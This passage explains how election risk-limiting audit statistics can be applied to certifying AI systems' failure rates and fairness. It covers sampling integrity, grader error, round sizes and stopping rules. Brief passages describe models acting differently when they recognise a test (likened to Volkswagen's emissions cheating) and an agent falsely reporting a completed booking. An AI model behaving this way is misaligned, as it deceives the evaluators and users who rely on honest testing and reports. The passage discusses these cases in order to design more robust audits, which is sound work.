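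The four-fifths rule fits SHANGRLA's structure. The tester draws one applicant from each of two groups. She gives the pair 1 point if the tool selected the applicant from the first group, plus 0.8 if it rejected the applicant from the second. The average score is above 0.8 exactly when the first group's selection rate is more than four-fifths of the second's. She has to test every pair of groups in both directions, but she needs no correction for multiple testing because the rule requires all of these claims to be true.

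The test needs more pairs when selections are rare. If a tool selects half of the applicants in both groups, the best fixed bet needs about 245 pairs in each direction, and the same pairs can be used for both. If the tool selects 10%, the bet needs about 2,170.

The Princeton thesis *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* develops two-group and multi-group audits of the four-fifths rule and tests them on employment datasets collected for Local Law 144. The audits detected violations every time. When the tools were fair, the multi-group audits verified this after sampling 66% of the data on average. The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, because a risk-limiting audit of an unfair tool should nearly always continue until the data run out. The saving of about a third of the data for fair tools is more informative, though it is much smaller than in a typical election audit. This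 may be partly because hiring datasets are small and the slowest pair of groups determines when the audit ends.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of running score but starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model treats two groups equally. In each round, the gambler bets on the difference between the model's outputs for one person from each group. The number of rounds needed to detect unfairness grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the groups. The method suits a regulator monitoring a deployed system but, like the test for token overbilling, it can't certify compliance.

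*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit with three possible verdicts: accept, reject and inconclusive. The audit compares how well the data fit the best explanation in which the gap between groups is within a tolerance and the best one in which it is not. The researchers tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five percentage points between men and women. Parity compares how often the model predicts a high income in each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who actually have a high income. The table shows some results for auditors who saw only the model's decisions, with 20 runs per row and at most 4,000 queries per run.

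| Dataset and criterion | True gap (points) | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, parity | 17.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| ACS, parity | 9.2 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2,349 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2,751 |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 2,711 |
| ACS, equal opportunity, less stable model | 0.9 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 1,257 |

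As in election audits, cases near the limit used the most data and often ended without a verdict. In these experiments, the auditors never accepted a model that violated the tolerance. But the method chooses both explanations after seeing the data, and Huang and colleagues had to raise BRAVO's stopping score because they took the same shortcut. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore describe their stopping limits as practical settings without exact error guarantees. The limit for acceptance is also based on a nominal 20% chance of missing a violation, which is too high for a certificate with a 5% risk limit.

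Their models also show why an auditor might need several fairness claims. One model, trained to give men and women equal rates of positive predictions, had a parity gap of 0.4 points on the Adult data but an equal opportunity gap of 32 points.

### Groups that nobody named in advance

So far, the tester has known which categories to check. But a system may also fail on a group nobody has thought of, such as graduate-level chemistry questions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies audits that search for such groups. In each round, the auditor picks a group that looks weak, draws a random item from it, has the output graded and uses the result to choose the next group.

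The audit tests two opposed null hypotheses. The model's null is that every group making up at least a certain share of the population (5% in the experiments) meets a target accuracy. Rejecting it shows that the system has a weak group. The auditor's null is that, within a set budget of m rounds, her search will settle on groups below the target and stay there. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

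The first test needs no correction for the number of groups she tries. If the model's null hypothesis is true, every group meets the target, so any bet that a group falls short is fair or unfavourable, however she chooses it. If the target is 85% and she bets on an accuracy of 60%, each wrong answer multiplies her score by 2.67 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.71. If she finds a group with a true accuracy of 60%, she needs about 16 items on average to reach a score of 20.

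The auditor can't usefully test her own null before round m, because until then a search that is about to find a weak group can produce exactly the same results as one that never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that before round m, any valid test rejects her null with probability at most α, even when the null is false. At round m, she starts a second running score, which rises when the chosen groups do well. The audit can stop when either score reaches 1/α, again without a correction, because the two nulls can't both be true.

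However, both nulls can be false, because a weak group may exist that the auditor never finds. Suppose 5% of the population gets the right answer only half the time and everyone else gets it 98% of the time. An unskilled auditor who always samples from the whole population sees an accuracy of about 95.6%. If she bets on 95% once her budget is used up, she needs about 52 more items on average to reject her null. Rejecting it is correct, because her search did fail to find a weak group, even though one exists.

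Passing the audit rules out a weak group only if the search is good enough. Zhou and colleagues define a good enough search by a consistency condition, which requires that whenever a weak group exists, the accuracy of the groups the auditor chooses converges to a value below the target. They prove that under this condition the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Several methods can meet the condition, including random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict the system's accuracy. But the theorem doesn't establish how large a budget is enough, so an auditor with 40 rounds can't use it to calculate the chance that she has missed a weak group.

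The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. The target accuracy was 85%. In the flawed versions, accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the subject labels, so it had to learn from the question text where errors were likely. Each audit could use at most 250 questions, and the researchers ran 100 audits in each setting.

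The best method adapted its bets and divided the starting money among many possible starting times, so losses during the search for a weak group didn't use up the money for bets made after finding one. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start needed only 15–25 questions. Auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed the flawed models. When a model had no weak group, the adaptive auditors passed it too, but they needed substantially more questions than the weaker auditors because they kept choosing the groups that looked worst.

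The second experiment used a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had checked 81 notes for 28 categories, giving 2,268 judgments. The model agreed with 88% of these judgments overall and 58% in its worst category. With a target of 83%, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without knowing the category labels. The best method again rejected the model's null more often than every other auditor except one that had been told which categories were weak.

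These experiments support using the method to find weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues warn against calling a system robust when the auditor is weak. A red team's failure to find a problem likewise doesn't support a claim of robustness unless there is independent evidence that its search would have found a problem if one existed.

A uniform random sample can rule out weak groups without anyone having to identify them, but only if the system's overall failure rate is very low. If a group makes up at least 5% of the pool and fails on more than 15% of its items, it alone contributes more than 0.75 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Certifying an overall rate below 0.75% therefore rules out every such group. That takes at least 398 straight passes at a risk limit of 5%. As with the assertions for instant-runoff voting, this condition is sufficient but not necessary. A system that fails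 on 2% of items in every group has no weak group, but its overall failure rate is too high to certify this way.

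## What is sampled, and whether the record can be trusted

A risk limit holds only if the auditor draws at random from a complete list and each record she draws is accurate. The tests in the previous sections can't detect a failure of either condition. Election officials therefore check the list and the records before they sample, and an AI tester needs to do the same.

### The check before the audit

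A ballot manifest lists how many ballots each box holds, such as 301 in box 1 and 199 in box 2. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, insist that officials build the manifest without using the voting system's own counts. People sometimes scan a box twice or forget to scan one. A manifest copied from the scanner's totals would repeat the mistake, so ballots from a forgotten box could not be sampled.

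Officials also use a compliance audit to gather evidence that the paper is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. Following Appel and Stark's list, they check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the number that came back voted, spoiled or unused, and that no polling place returned more ballots than its pollbook has signatures. They review decisions about who was eligible to vote, compare the numbers on tamper-evident seals with the records, and read the custody logs. They watch the surveillance video from the storage room and look into voters' complaints.

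The chain of custody is the documented history of who controlled each ballot and machine. Verified Voting's *The Election Chain of Custody Blueprint* (2026) finds that practices vary widely between states, and warns readers not to mistake gaps in public documentation for gaps in security. The warning is fair to officials, but outsiders can't check a practice that nobody has documented. Appel and Stark think states should ideally publish the results of their compliance audits.

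A tester who samples from a company's logs needs similar accounts. The request count should come from a source other than the system under test, such as billing records, and should equal the total number of answers, refusals, timeouts and errors. Suppose the billing records show 1,000,000 requests in January, but the logs hold only 980,000, and the system failed on 2% of those. If every missing request was a failure, the true failure rate is 3.96%. That is still below a 5% threshold, but the tester needs about 2,450 items on average, instead of 247, to show it.

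### Commit first, then roll the dice

To start the audit of Pennsylvania's November 2026 election, ten state employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) used this number, called a seed, to choose the batches of ballots that counties would count by hand. If officials also publish the algorithm that turns the seed into a sample, anyone can repeat the selection.

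If attackers could predict the sample, they would know which ballots they could safely miscount, and officials who could choose the seed in private could keep trying seeds until they got a sample that suited them. In an AI evaluation, a system exactly at the threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing with any one seed, so a developer who has privately graded the whole pool and can try 14 seeds has up to about a 50% chance of finding one that passes.

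Officials also have to publish their counts before they draw the random sample. Appel and Stark cite Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where officials learned which precincts had been selected for a recount and then altered the tallies there so that the recount would find no discrepancies.

Georgia used a cryptographic hash to show that its tallies had not changed. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. After the audit of the June 2026 primary runoff, the state released the machine tallies for every batch. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) explains that anyone can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one tweeted on 25 June. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since then. Counties also count ballots by hand because a match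 doesn't show that the tallies were right.

An AI tester should commit to the list of items, the exact model version or its stored outputs, the grader's instructions and the threshold before she rolls dice to select the sample. The developer and outside observers should watch the roll. She can commit to the test items by publishing a hash, which doesn't reveal them, so the developer can't train on them.

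### When the paper itself is wrong

The audit checks the reported outcome against the paper record, so it generally can't detect that the record is unreliable, as *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) warns. Stark concludes that an audit of an untrustworthy record can't limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner and can show only that counting errors didn't change the result.

Suppose 54,000 people vote for Alice and 46,000 for Bob, but someone replaces 4,650 of Alice's ballots with ballots for Bob. The paper ballots now show Bob winning by 50,650 to 49,350. If the machines count these ballots accurately, the audit will confirm Bob. If the machines counted the ballots before the swap and reported Alice, the audit will probably lead to a full count, and officials will then replace Alice, the true winner, with Bob. Lowering the risk limit makes this error more likely.

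Ballot-marking devices can make the paper record wrong without anyone touching the ballot boxes. The voter chooses candidates on a screen, and the device prints a paper ballot. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, argue that no audit can confirm such an election, because a hacked device can print votes that the voter never chose. Only the voter can notice, and few check carefully. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee, where 47% of voters didn't look at their printed ballots at all. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at ballots with 18 contests. In an experiment where the device changed one vote on every ballot, only 7% of voters noticed.

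If hacked devices alter 5% of the votes and 7% of the affected voters notice and get a fresh ballot, 4.65% of the votes are still stolen, the same number as in Alice's contest. About one voter in 285 complains, and officials cannot tell whether the device or the voter made the mistake. Appel and colleagues say that a voting system should be contestable, meaning that it can produce public evidence of a problem whenever a software fault changes the outcome, and defensible, meaning that officials can publicly prove a correct outcome is correct. They argue that hand-marked paper ballots, kept secure, are the only practical technology with both properties.

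Other researchers are more optimistic about the devices. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) finds that most voters can spot changes but most don't check, so officials could concentrate on getting them to check. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022) cites an analysis in which 76% of voters could detect the changes. If 76% of all affected voters caught the change, the number of votes stolen in Alice's contest would fall from 4,650 to 1,200, and she would still win. Officials would also find it harder to ignore 3,800 complaints than 350.

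*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) argues that officials can audit the devices well enough to trust them. Stark and Xie (2019) disagree in *They may look and look, yet not see*. They derive lower bounds showing that neither casting test votes nor monitoring how many ballots voters reject can reliably detect faults large enough to change an outcome.

The devices also serve a purpose that pens can't. Federal law requires private and independent voting, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) notes that some advocacy groups see the devices as a way to provide it. Verified Voting (2020) recommended letting each voter choose between a pen and a device.

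In Georgia, machines count votes from a printed QR code, which voters can't read. Georgia Recorder's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit that challenged Georgia's electronic voting machine system* (2025) reports that the judge found the plaintiffs lacked standing but still had substantial concerns about the technology. The Georgia Secretary of State (2025) called the system secure and auditable. ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026) reports that in June 2026 lawmakers put off replacing the codes until 2028 and required hand recounts in some very close statewide races. However, people doing a hand recount can only read what the device printed.

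Appel and Stark compare relying on a voting system's own electronic record to "asking a defendant whether he is guilty". The same problem arises in AI testing whenever the system being tested writes its own record. A travel-booking program may report that it booked the right flight when it didn't, and a grader that reads only that report doesn't check the booking. The airline's records are a better source because the program can't write them.

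They also argue that an audit relying on scanned images of ballots still has to check those images against the paper, so it can't reduce the number of paper ballots that people examine. Likewise, a tester who grades short summaries of an agent's work has to check that the summaries match the full transcripts.

### What the pool represents

An election audit starts after all the votes have been cast, but an AI company usually wants to know how its model will behave on requests that nobody has sent yet. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that requests shift over time, users adapt to the system's answers, and people find new uses after release. The table compares three pools from which a tester could sample.

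| Pool | What a certificate covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The failure rate on a fixed list of test items | Whether real requests are similar, and whether the model saw the items in training |
| Logged traffic | The failure rate on requests received in a stated period | Later requests, and requests missing from the logs |
| Synthetic set | The failure rate on prompts from a stated generator | Whether real requests resemble the generated ones |

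Logged traffic is the closest to an election because the outputs already exist, the list is finite, and the tester could in principle grade all of it. But logs don't include correct labels, which Vadlamani and colleagues note may arrive late or never. Filtering the logs to match the scope of an audit can also introduce errors. A synthetic generator can supply new items after the developer has fixed the model, but if it never runs out of items, the tester can't do a full count.

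Even a perfect audit of logged traffic can go out of date quickly. Suppose a system fails on 1% of short questions and 11% of long tasks. In January, long tasks make up a tenth of requests, so the failure rate is 2% and the tester certifies it against a 5% threshold. The certificate is still correct for January's traffic, but by June half of the requests are long tasks and the failure rate is 6%, even though the model hasn't changed.

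The tester could leave some room for change. Suppose at most a share δ of next month's requests are of new kinds, on which the system might always fail, and the rest resemble January's. If January's failure rate is r, next month's is at most

(1 − δ)r + δ.

If δ is 2%, she has to show that January's rate is below about 3.06% to conclude that next month's will be below 5%. If δ is 5%, even a January rate of zero isn't enough. This calculation treats unfamiliar requests like missing ballots. But Stark's method for missing ballots requires a trustworthy upper limit on their number, and nobody can supply one for a model's future use.

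Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor deployed systems continuously. A tester could issue a certificate each month for the month just ended. However, at a risk limit of 5%, a system that stays exactly at the threshold has up to a 46% chance of receiving at least one false certificate in a year. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester could divide the risk among the twelve months, which raises the score needed each month from 20 to 240.

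### One prompt, many possible outputs

When a model's answers vary between runs, the tester has to decide what counts as one item. Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts, and the system fails one time in five on 100 of them but never on the others. If an item is one output, the failure rate is 2%. If an item is a prompt, and it counts as a failure when any of ten outputs fails, the rate is 8.9%. With a maximum allowed failure rate of 5%, the system would pass under the first definition and fail under the second. The rate per output suits a customer-service bot that answers each question once. For dangerous requests, the rate over ten attempts is more relevant, because a user who gets a refusal can try again.

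If the tester stores one output for each prompt, she has something like a box of marked ballots. Grading all 1,000 gives her the exact failure rate for the stored outputs, but not for the model. In this example, a set of stored outputs contains 20 failures on average, and the number typically varies by about four from set to set. To certify the model's average failure rate, she can draw prompts with replacement and generate a new output each time.

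She also can't treat several outputs from one prompt as separate draws. Suppose 5% of the prompts always lead to failures and the rest never do, which puts the system exactly at the threshold. If she grades ten outputs for each prompt, ten prompts that never fail give her 100 straight passes, more than the 97 she needs with the bets from the BRAVO example. She has about a 60% chance of drawing ten such prompts in a row, so her actual risk is at least about 60% instead of 5%.

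Appel and Stark explain that an election audit needs to sample about the same number of batches whatever their size, so an audit with batches of 500 ballots requires reading about 500 times as many ballots as one that samples them individually. A chatbot tester has the same problem if failures tend to cluster within conversations, and should then draw whole conversations and give each one a single score.

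### Errors in the answer key

Many benchmarks grade outputs automatically against stored answers or tests, which can be wrong. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the tests rejected a perfect system's solutions to all 82, the system's measured failure rate would be too high to certify it even against a 15% threshold.

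OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. This is called contamination, and it can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has seen 60% of a benchmark and never fails on those items, but fails on 10% of the rest. Its failure rate on the benchmark is 4%, so the tester can truthfully certify that the rate is below 5%, although the model would fail on 10% of new problems. Random sampling stops the developer from predicting which items the tester will draw, but that doesn't help if the model has trained on most of the pool.

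### When the grader's error is larger than the margin

Ballots are usually easy to read. Appel and Stark report that in Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, the state's canvassing board could interpret all but about one in 10,000 of the 2.4 million votes. AI outputs are often much harder to judge, and a small grading error can matter a great deal when the threshold is low.

Suppose a system fails on 6% of outputs, but the grader passes a third of those failures and makes no other mistakes. The measured failure rate is 4%, which is two points below the true rate and one point below the threshold. If the tester bets well, she certifies the system after about 2,660 items on average. She can lower the risk limit to 0.1% and grade about 6,130 items instead, but the system still fails on 6% of outputs, because the larger sample only gives her stronger evidence about the grader's verdicts.

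Now suppose another system fails on 3% of outputs, and its grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of all outputs by mistake. The measured rate is again 4%. The labels look the same for both systems, so no test based on them alone can show which one meets the threshold.

The tester needs an upper limit on the share of outputs that are failures but that the grader passes. If that share is at most m, she can certify a true failure rate below 5% by showing that the measured rate is below 5% − m. If m is two percentage points, the measured rate has to be below 3%, and neither system qualifies. If m could be five points, no measured rate is low enough. People can check a sample of the grader's labels, as in a comparison audit, but they may also miss failures, so the tester needs a limit on their errors too.

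### Models that recognise a test, and models that change

Some current models can often tell that a prompt comes from a test, though this varies by model and test. This matters if they behave differently when they recognise a test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. Suppose a model fails on 1% of items when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't, and it recognises 90% of the test items. Its measured failure rate is 1.9%, so a tester who assumes 2% can certify it after about 230 items. But the model fails on 10% of real requests if it never mistakes them for tests.

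If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, more test items of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Sampling from logged traffic is more promising, because the model produced those outputs during ordinary use. The tester could also compare failure rates on logged requests and similar test items, although some of the difference in rates might come from the requests themselves.

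A provider may also update a model without telling anyone, and an outside tester with only remote access may not notice. Suppose the old version passes 90 items in a row, which brings the score to 16.4, and the provider then switches to a version that fails on a fifth of items. The new version needs only seven straight passes to bring the score to 20, and it has about a 21% chance of getting them. The tester therefore has to restart the score at 1 whenever the model changes. If she can't find out whether it has changed, she can collect all the outputs first and certify only those, but she still can't be sure which version the certificate describes.

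A deployed system includes more than the model. Vadlamani and colleagues describe pipelines that combine several models with data sources and other software. A change to a search tool or a content filter can alter the failure rate even if the model stays the same, so the certificate has to identify those parts too.

### Counting missing items against the claim

Election officials count a missing ballot in the way least favourable to the reported outcome. Stark proved that this preserves the risk limit, because the reported winner can't have done worse on the missing ballots than the audit assumes.

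AI testers can use the same rule for timeouts and outputs that the grader can't judge. Suppose that, of 1,000 items, the system clearly fails on 10 and times out on 40. If the tester drops the timeouts, the failure rate is about 1%. If she counts them as failures, it is 5%, and the system misses the threshold. Dropping them would be safe only if she knew the system would have done as well on those items as on the rest. The hardest tasks may well be the ones that time out.

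Which outcome is least favourable depends on the claim. If the tester wants to show that a model can complete fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous tasks, a timeout has to count as a completed task. Otherwise, a model that only needed more time would look harmless.

Counting timeouts as failures can greatly increase the number of items needed. The tester can reduce that number by allowing retries, as long as she sets the number of retries before the draw and applies it to every item. The certificate then covers the system with those retries allowed.

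### What a narrow certificate is worth

A certificate that covers only one pool, one grader and one model version can still be useful, just as an election audit is useful despite its narrow claim. The audit checks whether counting errors changed the result, and officials rely on other evidence about eligibility and custody. It is not meant to show that the campaign was fair or that the next election will be.

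Naming the criterion can also prevent some disputes. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates, and the tool's developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness. If a certificate names its definition, readers know what the auditor tested, although this doesn't settle which definition is right.

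Suppose a certificate states that a specific version of a model failed on fewer than 5% of a hospital's logged questions in June, according to two doctors who graded a sample. If the logs were complete and the doctors graded accurately, the hospital has good reason to keep using the model for similar questions in July. A regulator deciding whether to allow the same model to give advice directly to patients would need a different pool of questions.

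## Rounds, deadlines and what happens when the test does not stop

BRAVO and ALPHA let an auditor check the running score after every ballot. In practice, officials draw hundreds or thousands of ballots before checking it, and they usually have a legal deadline for finishing. AI testers also tend to send outputs to graders in batches and work within a budget. Batches and deadlines both affect which test works best, and anyone with a deadline needs a plan in case the test hasn't stopped by then.

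### Why officials draw ballots in rounds

Broadrick and colleagues know of no ballot-polling audit of a government election in which officials drew ballots one at a time. In a statewide audit, the state has to choose the sample, tell each county which ballots to find and wait for the results. Finding and reading a ballot takes about 75 seconds, and perhaps twice as long if officials have to open a new box. With large rounds, officials can take several ballots from each box they open.

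Officials also worry about misleading samples, in which the loser leads even though the reported winner won. In simulations of Virginia's 2016 presidential contest, up to one in five audits with small rounds produced such a sample at some point. When each round was large enough to have a 95% chance of finishing the audit, about one in 1,000 did.

Many officials therefore want a first round large enough that the audit will probably end there. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests drawing two to four times as many ballots as BRAVO needs on average, for roughly a 90% chance of finishing in one round. With a margin of five percentage points and a 5% risk limit, the average is about 2,400 ballots, so the first round would need 4,800 to 9,600.

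### What BRAVO wastes at the end of a round

The first round has to be this large partly because BRAVO's score can pass its target during a round and fall back before the end. *Minerva* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a reported share of 75%, a risk limit of 10% and rounds of 20 ballots. The score reaches its target of 10 at the 22nd ballot, but it is below 10 again when officials check it after 40 and 60 ballots, so they don't stop until 80.

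If officials record the order of the ballots, they can apply the rule to each ballot in turn afterwards and stop after 40. This is valid because Ville's inequality covers the highest score reached at any point. But officials would then be ignoring the last 18 ballots, and they may struggle to explain why the audit passed when those ballots weakened the evidence.

MINERVA uses all the ballots in the round and doesn't need their order. Suppose officials draw 50 ballots in this contest, and 32 are for the reported winner. BRAVO compares the chance of getting exactly 32 under each hypothesis. Those chances are 2.64% if the reported share is right and 1.60% in a tie, so the ratio is 1.65. MINERVA compares the chance of getting at least 32, which is about 97% if the reported share is right and 3.2% in a tie, so the ratio is about 30 and the audit stops. To stop in this round, MINERVA needs 31 votes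 for the winner, while BRAVO needs 34.

In later rounds, MINERVA calculates the same ratio but leaves out samples that would already have ended the audit. Its rule ensures that, in every round,

P(stop in this round | tie) ≤ α × P(stop in this round | reported result is right).

Summed over all rounds, the chance of stopping when the vote is actually tied is at most α times the chance of stopping when the reported result is right. That second chance can't exceed 1, so the risk is at most α.

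For Michigan's 2020 presidential contest, with a 10% risk limit, a first round with a 90% chance of finishing the audit needs 8,807 ballots under MINERVA. BRAVO needs 12,293 if officials record the order in which ballots are drawn and 18,161 if they don't. Across the states, BRAVO needs about twice as many ballots as MINERVA when the order isn't recorded.

Officials using MINERVA have to fix the sizes of all rounds before they start. MINERVA's calculation for the second round averages over every possible first-round result and assumes the same second-round size in each case. Broadrick and colleagues say it is an open question whether MINERVA limits the risk when officials choose the next round's size after seeing the results so far.

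### Choosing the next round after seeing the last

Broadrick and colleagues designed PROVIDENCE to remove this restriction. Its first round is the same as MINERVA's. In each later round, officials calculate BRAVO's score for all the earlier ballots and multiply it by MINERVA's ratio for the new ballots alone. They stop if the product reaches 1/α. The inequality above then holds separately for every possible earlier result, so the next round can be any size, as long as officials choose the size before the round begins.

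In one example, the margin is 1%, the risk limit is 10%, and the first round has 17,272 ballots. The audit stops if at least 8,725 of those ballots are for the winner. The table shows what happens after two first-round results that fall short of that number. MINERVA's round sizes come from the default schedule in Arlo, a widely used audit program.

| Votes for the winner in first round | MINERVA: total ballots after second round | Chance of stopping in second round | PROVIDENCE: total ballots after second round | Chance of stopping in second round |
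|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,724 | 43,180 | 95.4% | 34,078 | 90% |
| 8,637 | 43,180 | 72.7% | 58,007 | 90% |

In simulations of Virginia's contest, where each round had a 95% chance of finishing the audit, BRAVO needed more than twice as many ballots as PROVIDENCE when checked at the end of each round, and 1.4 times as many when the ballot order was recorded. The difference in total work is smaller. If organising a round takes as much work as reading 1,000 ballots, and officials choose the best round sizes for each method, BRAVO takes about 1.3 times as much work as PROVIDENCE with end-of-round checks and about 1.1 times as much with the order recorded.

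The Rhode Island Board of Elections tried PROVIDENCE in February 2022, on a local question about school construction from the previous November. The reported margin was about 26 percentage points and the risk limit was 10%. The audit finished in one round of 140 ballots, with a p-value of 4.2%. For the same ballots, BRAVO's p-value was 5.4% with the order recorded and 36.6% without it, so officials checking BRAVO only at the end of the round would have needed another one. Only five of the first 11 ballots were for the winning side, so a very small first round would have been misleading.

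The trial showed that officials could use the method, but it had only one round, so it didn't test the flexibility that distinguishes PROVIDENCE from MINERVA. The simulations are better evidence for the savings, though they assume the reported results are right.

### Batches of AI outputs

Suppose an AI tester sends 300 outputs to human graders in one batch. The threshold is a 5% failure rate, and she assumes the system's rate is 2%. If she checks BRAVO's score only at the end, she can certify the system with at most six failures, while MINERVA allows eight. If the true rate is 2%, using MINERVA instead of BRAVO raises her chance of certifying the system from 61% to 85%.

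If there are nine failures, PROVIDENCE lets her choose the size of the next batch. BRAVO's score for the first 300 outputs is 2.2, so the ratio for the new outputs has to be at least 9. With a second batch of 200, she can certify the system if at most five fail. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of that is 79%. With MINERVA, she could do this only if she had fixed the size of the second batch before starting the first. MINERVA therefore suits a tester whose contract with her graders sets the batch sizes in advance.

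The proofs for both methods assume that every result is a pass or a failure, that the tester draws items with replacement, and that she fixes the assumed failure rate beforehand. They also require her to wait for the whole batch. If she looks at the first 150 grades and stops because they are good, she has added a round that wasn't in the plan, and the outputs that finish first may be the easiest.

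ALPHA suits batches with partial credit or with bets that adjust to the results. AI testers usually know the order in which they drew the items, so they can apply ALPHA item by item after the grades arrive. Updating less often may require only slightly more items. In simulated election audits, *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) updated the weights of its tests only every 25 ballots to save computing time, and predicted that this would increase sample sizes only slightly.

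A large batch also makes a wrong guess about the failure rate less harmful. If the tester in the BRAVO example had planned her 5,000 items, 200 of which failed, as a single round, MINERVA's ratio would have been over 1,000, and she could have certified the system despite her wrong guess of 2%.

A tester comparing many models can save more by removing each model from later batches once its own test finishes. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard and tested whether each model belonged in the top three. Removing models individually took 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all models stopped at the same time.

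### The cost of a hard limit

Suppose the tester can grade at most 300 items. If she checks BRAVO after every item, a system with a 2% failure rate has a 74% chance of passing within the limit, compared with 85% for MINERVA's single round. With BRAVO, though, she grades only about 203 items on average.

The chance is lower because BRAVO reserves part of its risk for samples she will never draw. A system exactly at the threshold has about a 4.9% chance of passing eventually, but only a 3.6% chance of passing within 300 items. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* likewise notes that an election audit could have a higher chance of stopping early at the same risk limit if officials set a maximum sample, after which they count every ballot.

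One solution, from *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025), is to base each bet on how many draws remain and how much the score still has to grow. Suppose the tester has a score of 10, needs 20, and has 20 draws left. If she keeps betting as though the failure rate is 2%, even 20 straight passes will bring the score only to 18.6. If she stakes her whole score on each draw, she needs 14 straight passes, and a system with a 2% failure rate has a 75% chance of achieving that.

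Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, work out when a tester with a deadline should bet more boldly. If she is roughly on schedule, she should stay close to the Kelly bet, which gives the fastest long-run growth. Larger bets can improve her chance of finishing in time if she is far behind, and smaller bets can improve it if she is ahead. They also trained a program on simulated data to choose the bets. The risk limit still holds because the program chooses each bet using only earlier results.

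Another approach starts from an ordinary test with a fixed sample size and stops early if the final result is predictable enough. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, calculate the probability that the fixed test would reject the null hypothesis at the planned end, assuming the null is true for all remaining results. The test stops once this probability reaches a set level.

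A system passes the 300-item test if it fails at most eight items. A system with five failures after 250 items will pass if it fails at most three of the last 50, and the chance of that is 76% even if its failure rate is at the 5% threshold. For a system at the threshold, the probability of passing starts at 3.4% and is updated after each item, and its expected value after the next item always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 69% is at most 3.4% / 0.69, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore certify a system as soon as the probability, calculated for a 5% failure rate, reaches 69%, so she can certify this one after 250 items. With this rule, a system with a 2% failure rate still has at least an 85% chance of passing.

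This version, known as stochastic curtailment, dates from 1982. Holmes and Walker improve on it by using simulation instead of Ville's inequality to find the stopping level. In their examples, when the null is false, the test typically needs 20–25% fewer observations on average than a fixed test. Its maximum sample has to be only about 2% larger to match the fixed test's power (the chance of rejecting a false null).

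In one simulation, the fixed test had 90% power and the new method 91%, while an anytime-valid test based on likelihood ratios had 44%. That gap is much larger than the one between 85% and 74% in the 300-item example, where BRAVO's assumed rate was exactly right. *Rank Confidence Sequences* also finds that anytime-valid methods lose little at a look planned in advance. The loss clearly depends on which betting test the tester would otherwise use.

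A test that makes full use of its deadline usually can't be continued past it. Voráček and Orabona explain that the best bets for a fixed deadline always end with the gambler either at her target or bankrupt. The fixed test also ends after 300 items. A tester who might get more money later should use BRAVO or ALPHA, which let her continue from her current score.

### When the test has not stopped

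If an audit reaches its limit, election officials can count every ballot by hand. If they don't plan for this, an audit of a wrong outcome can go on indefinitely. Broadrick and colleagues simulated an audit of a contest based on Texas's 2020 presidential vote, in which the reported margin was 5.7 percentage points but the true result was a tie. They made each round large enough to give the audit a 90% chance of stopping if the reported result was right. After five rounds and 76,979 ballots, the audit hadn't stopped, and the score had fallen from 3.9 after the first round to almost zero. Broadrick and colleagues recommend that officials announce in advance the date by which the audit must either stop or become a full hand count.

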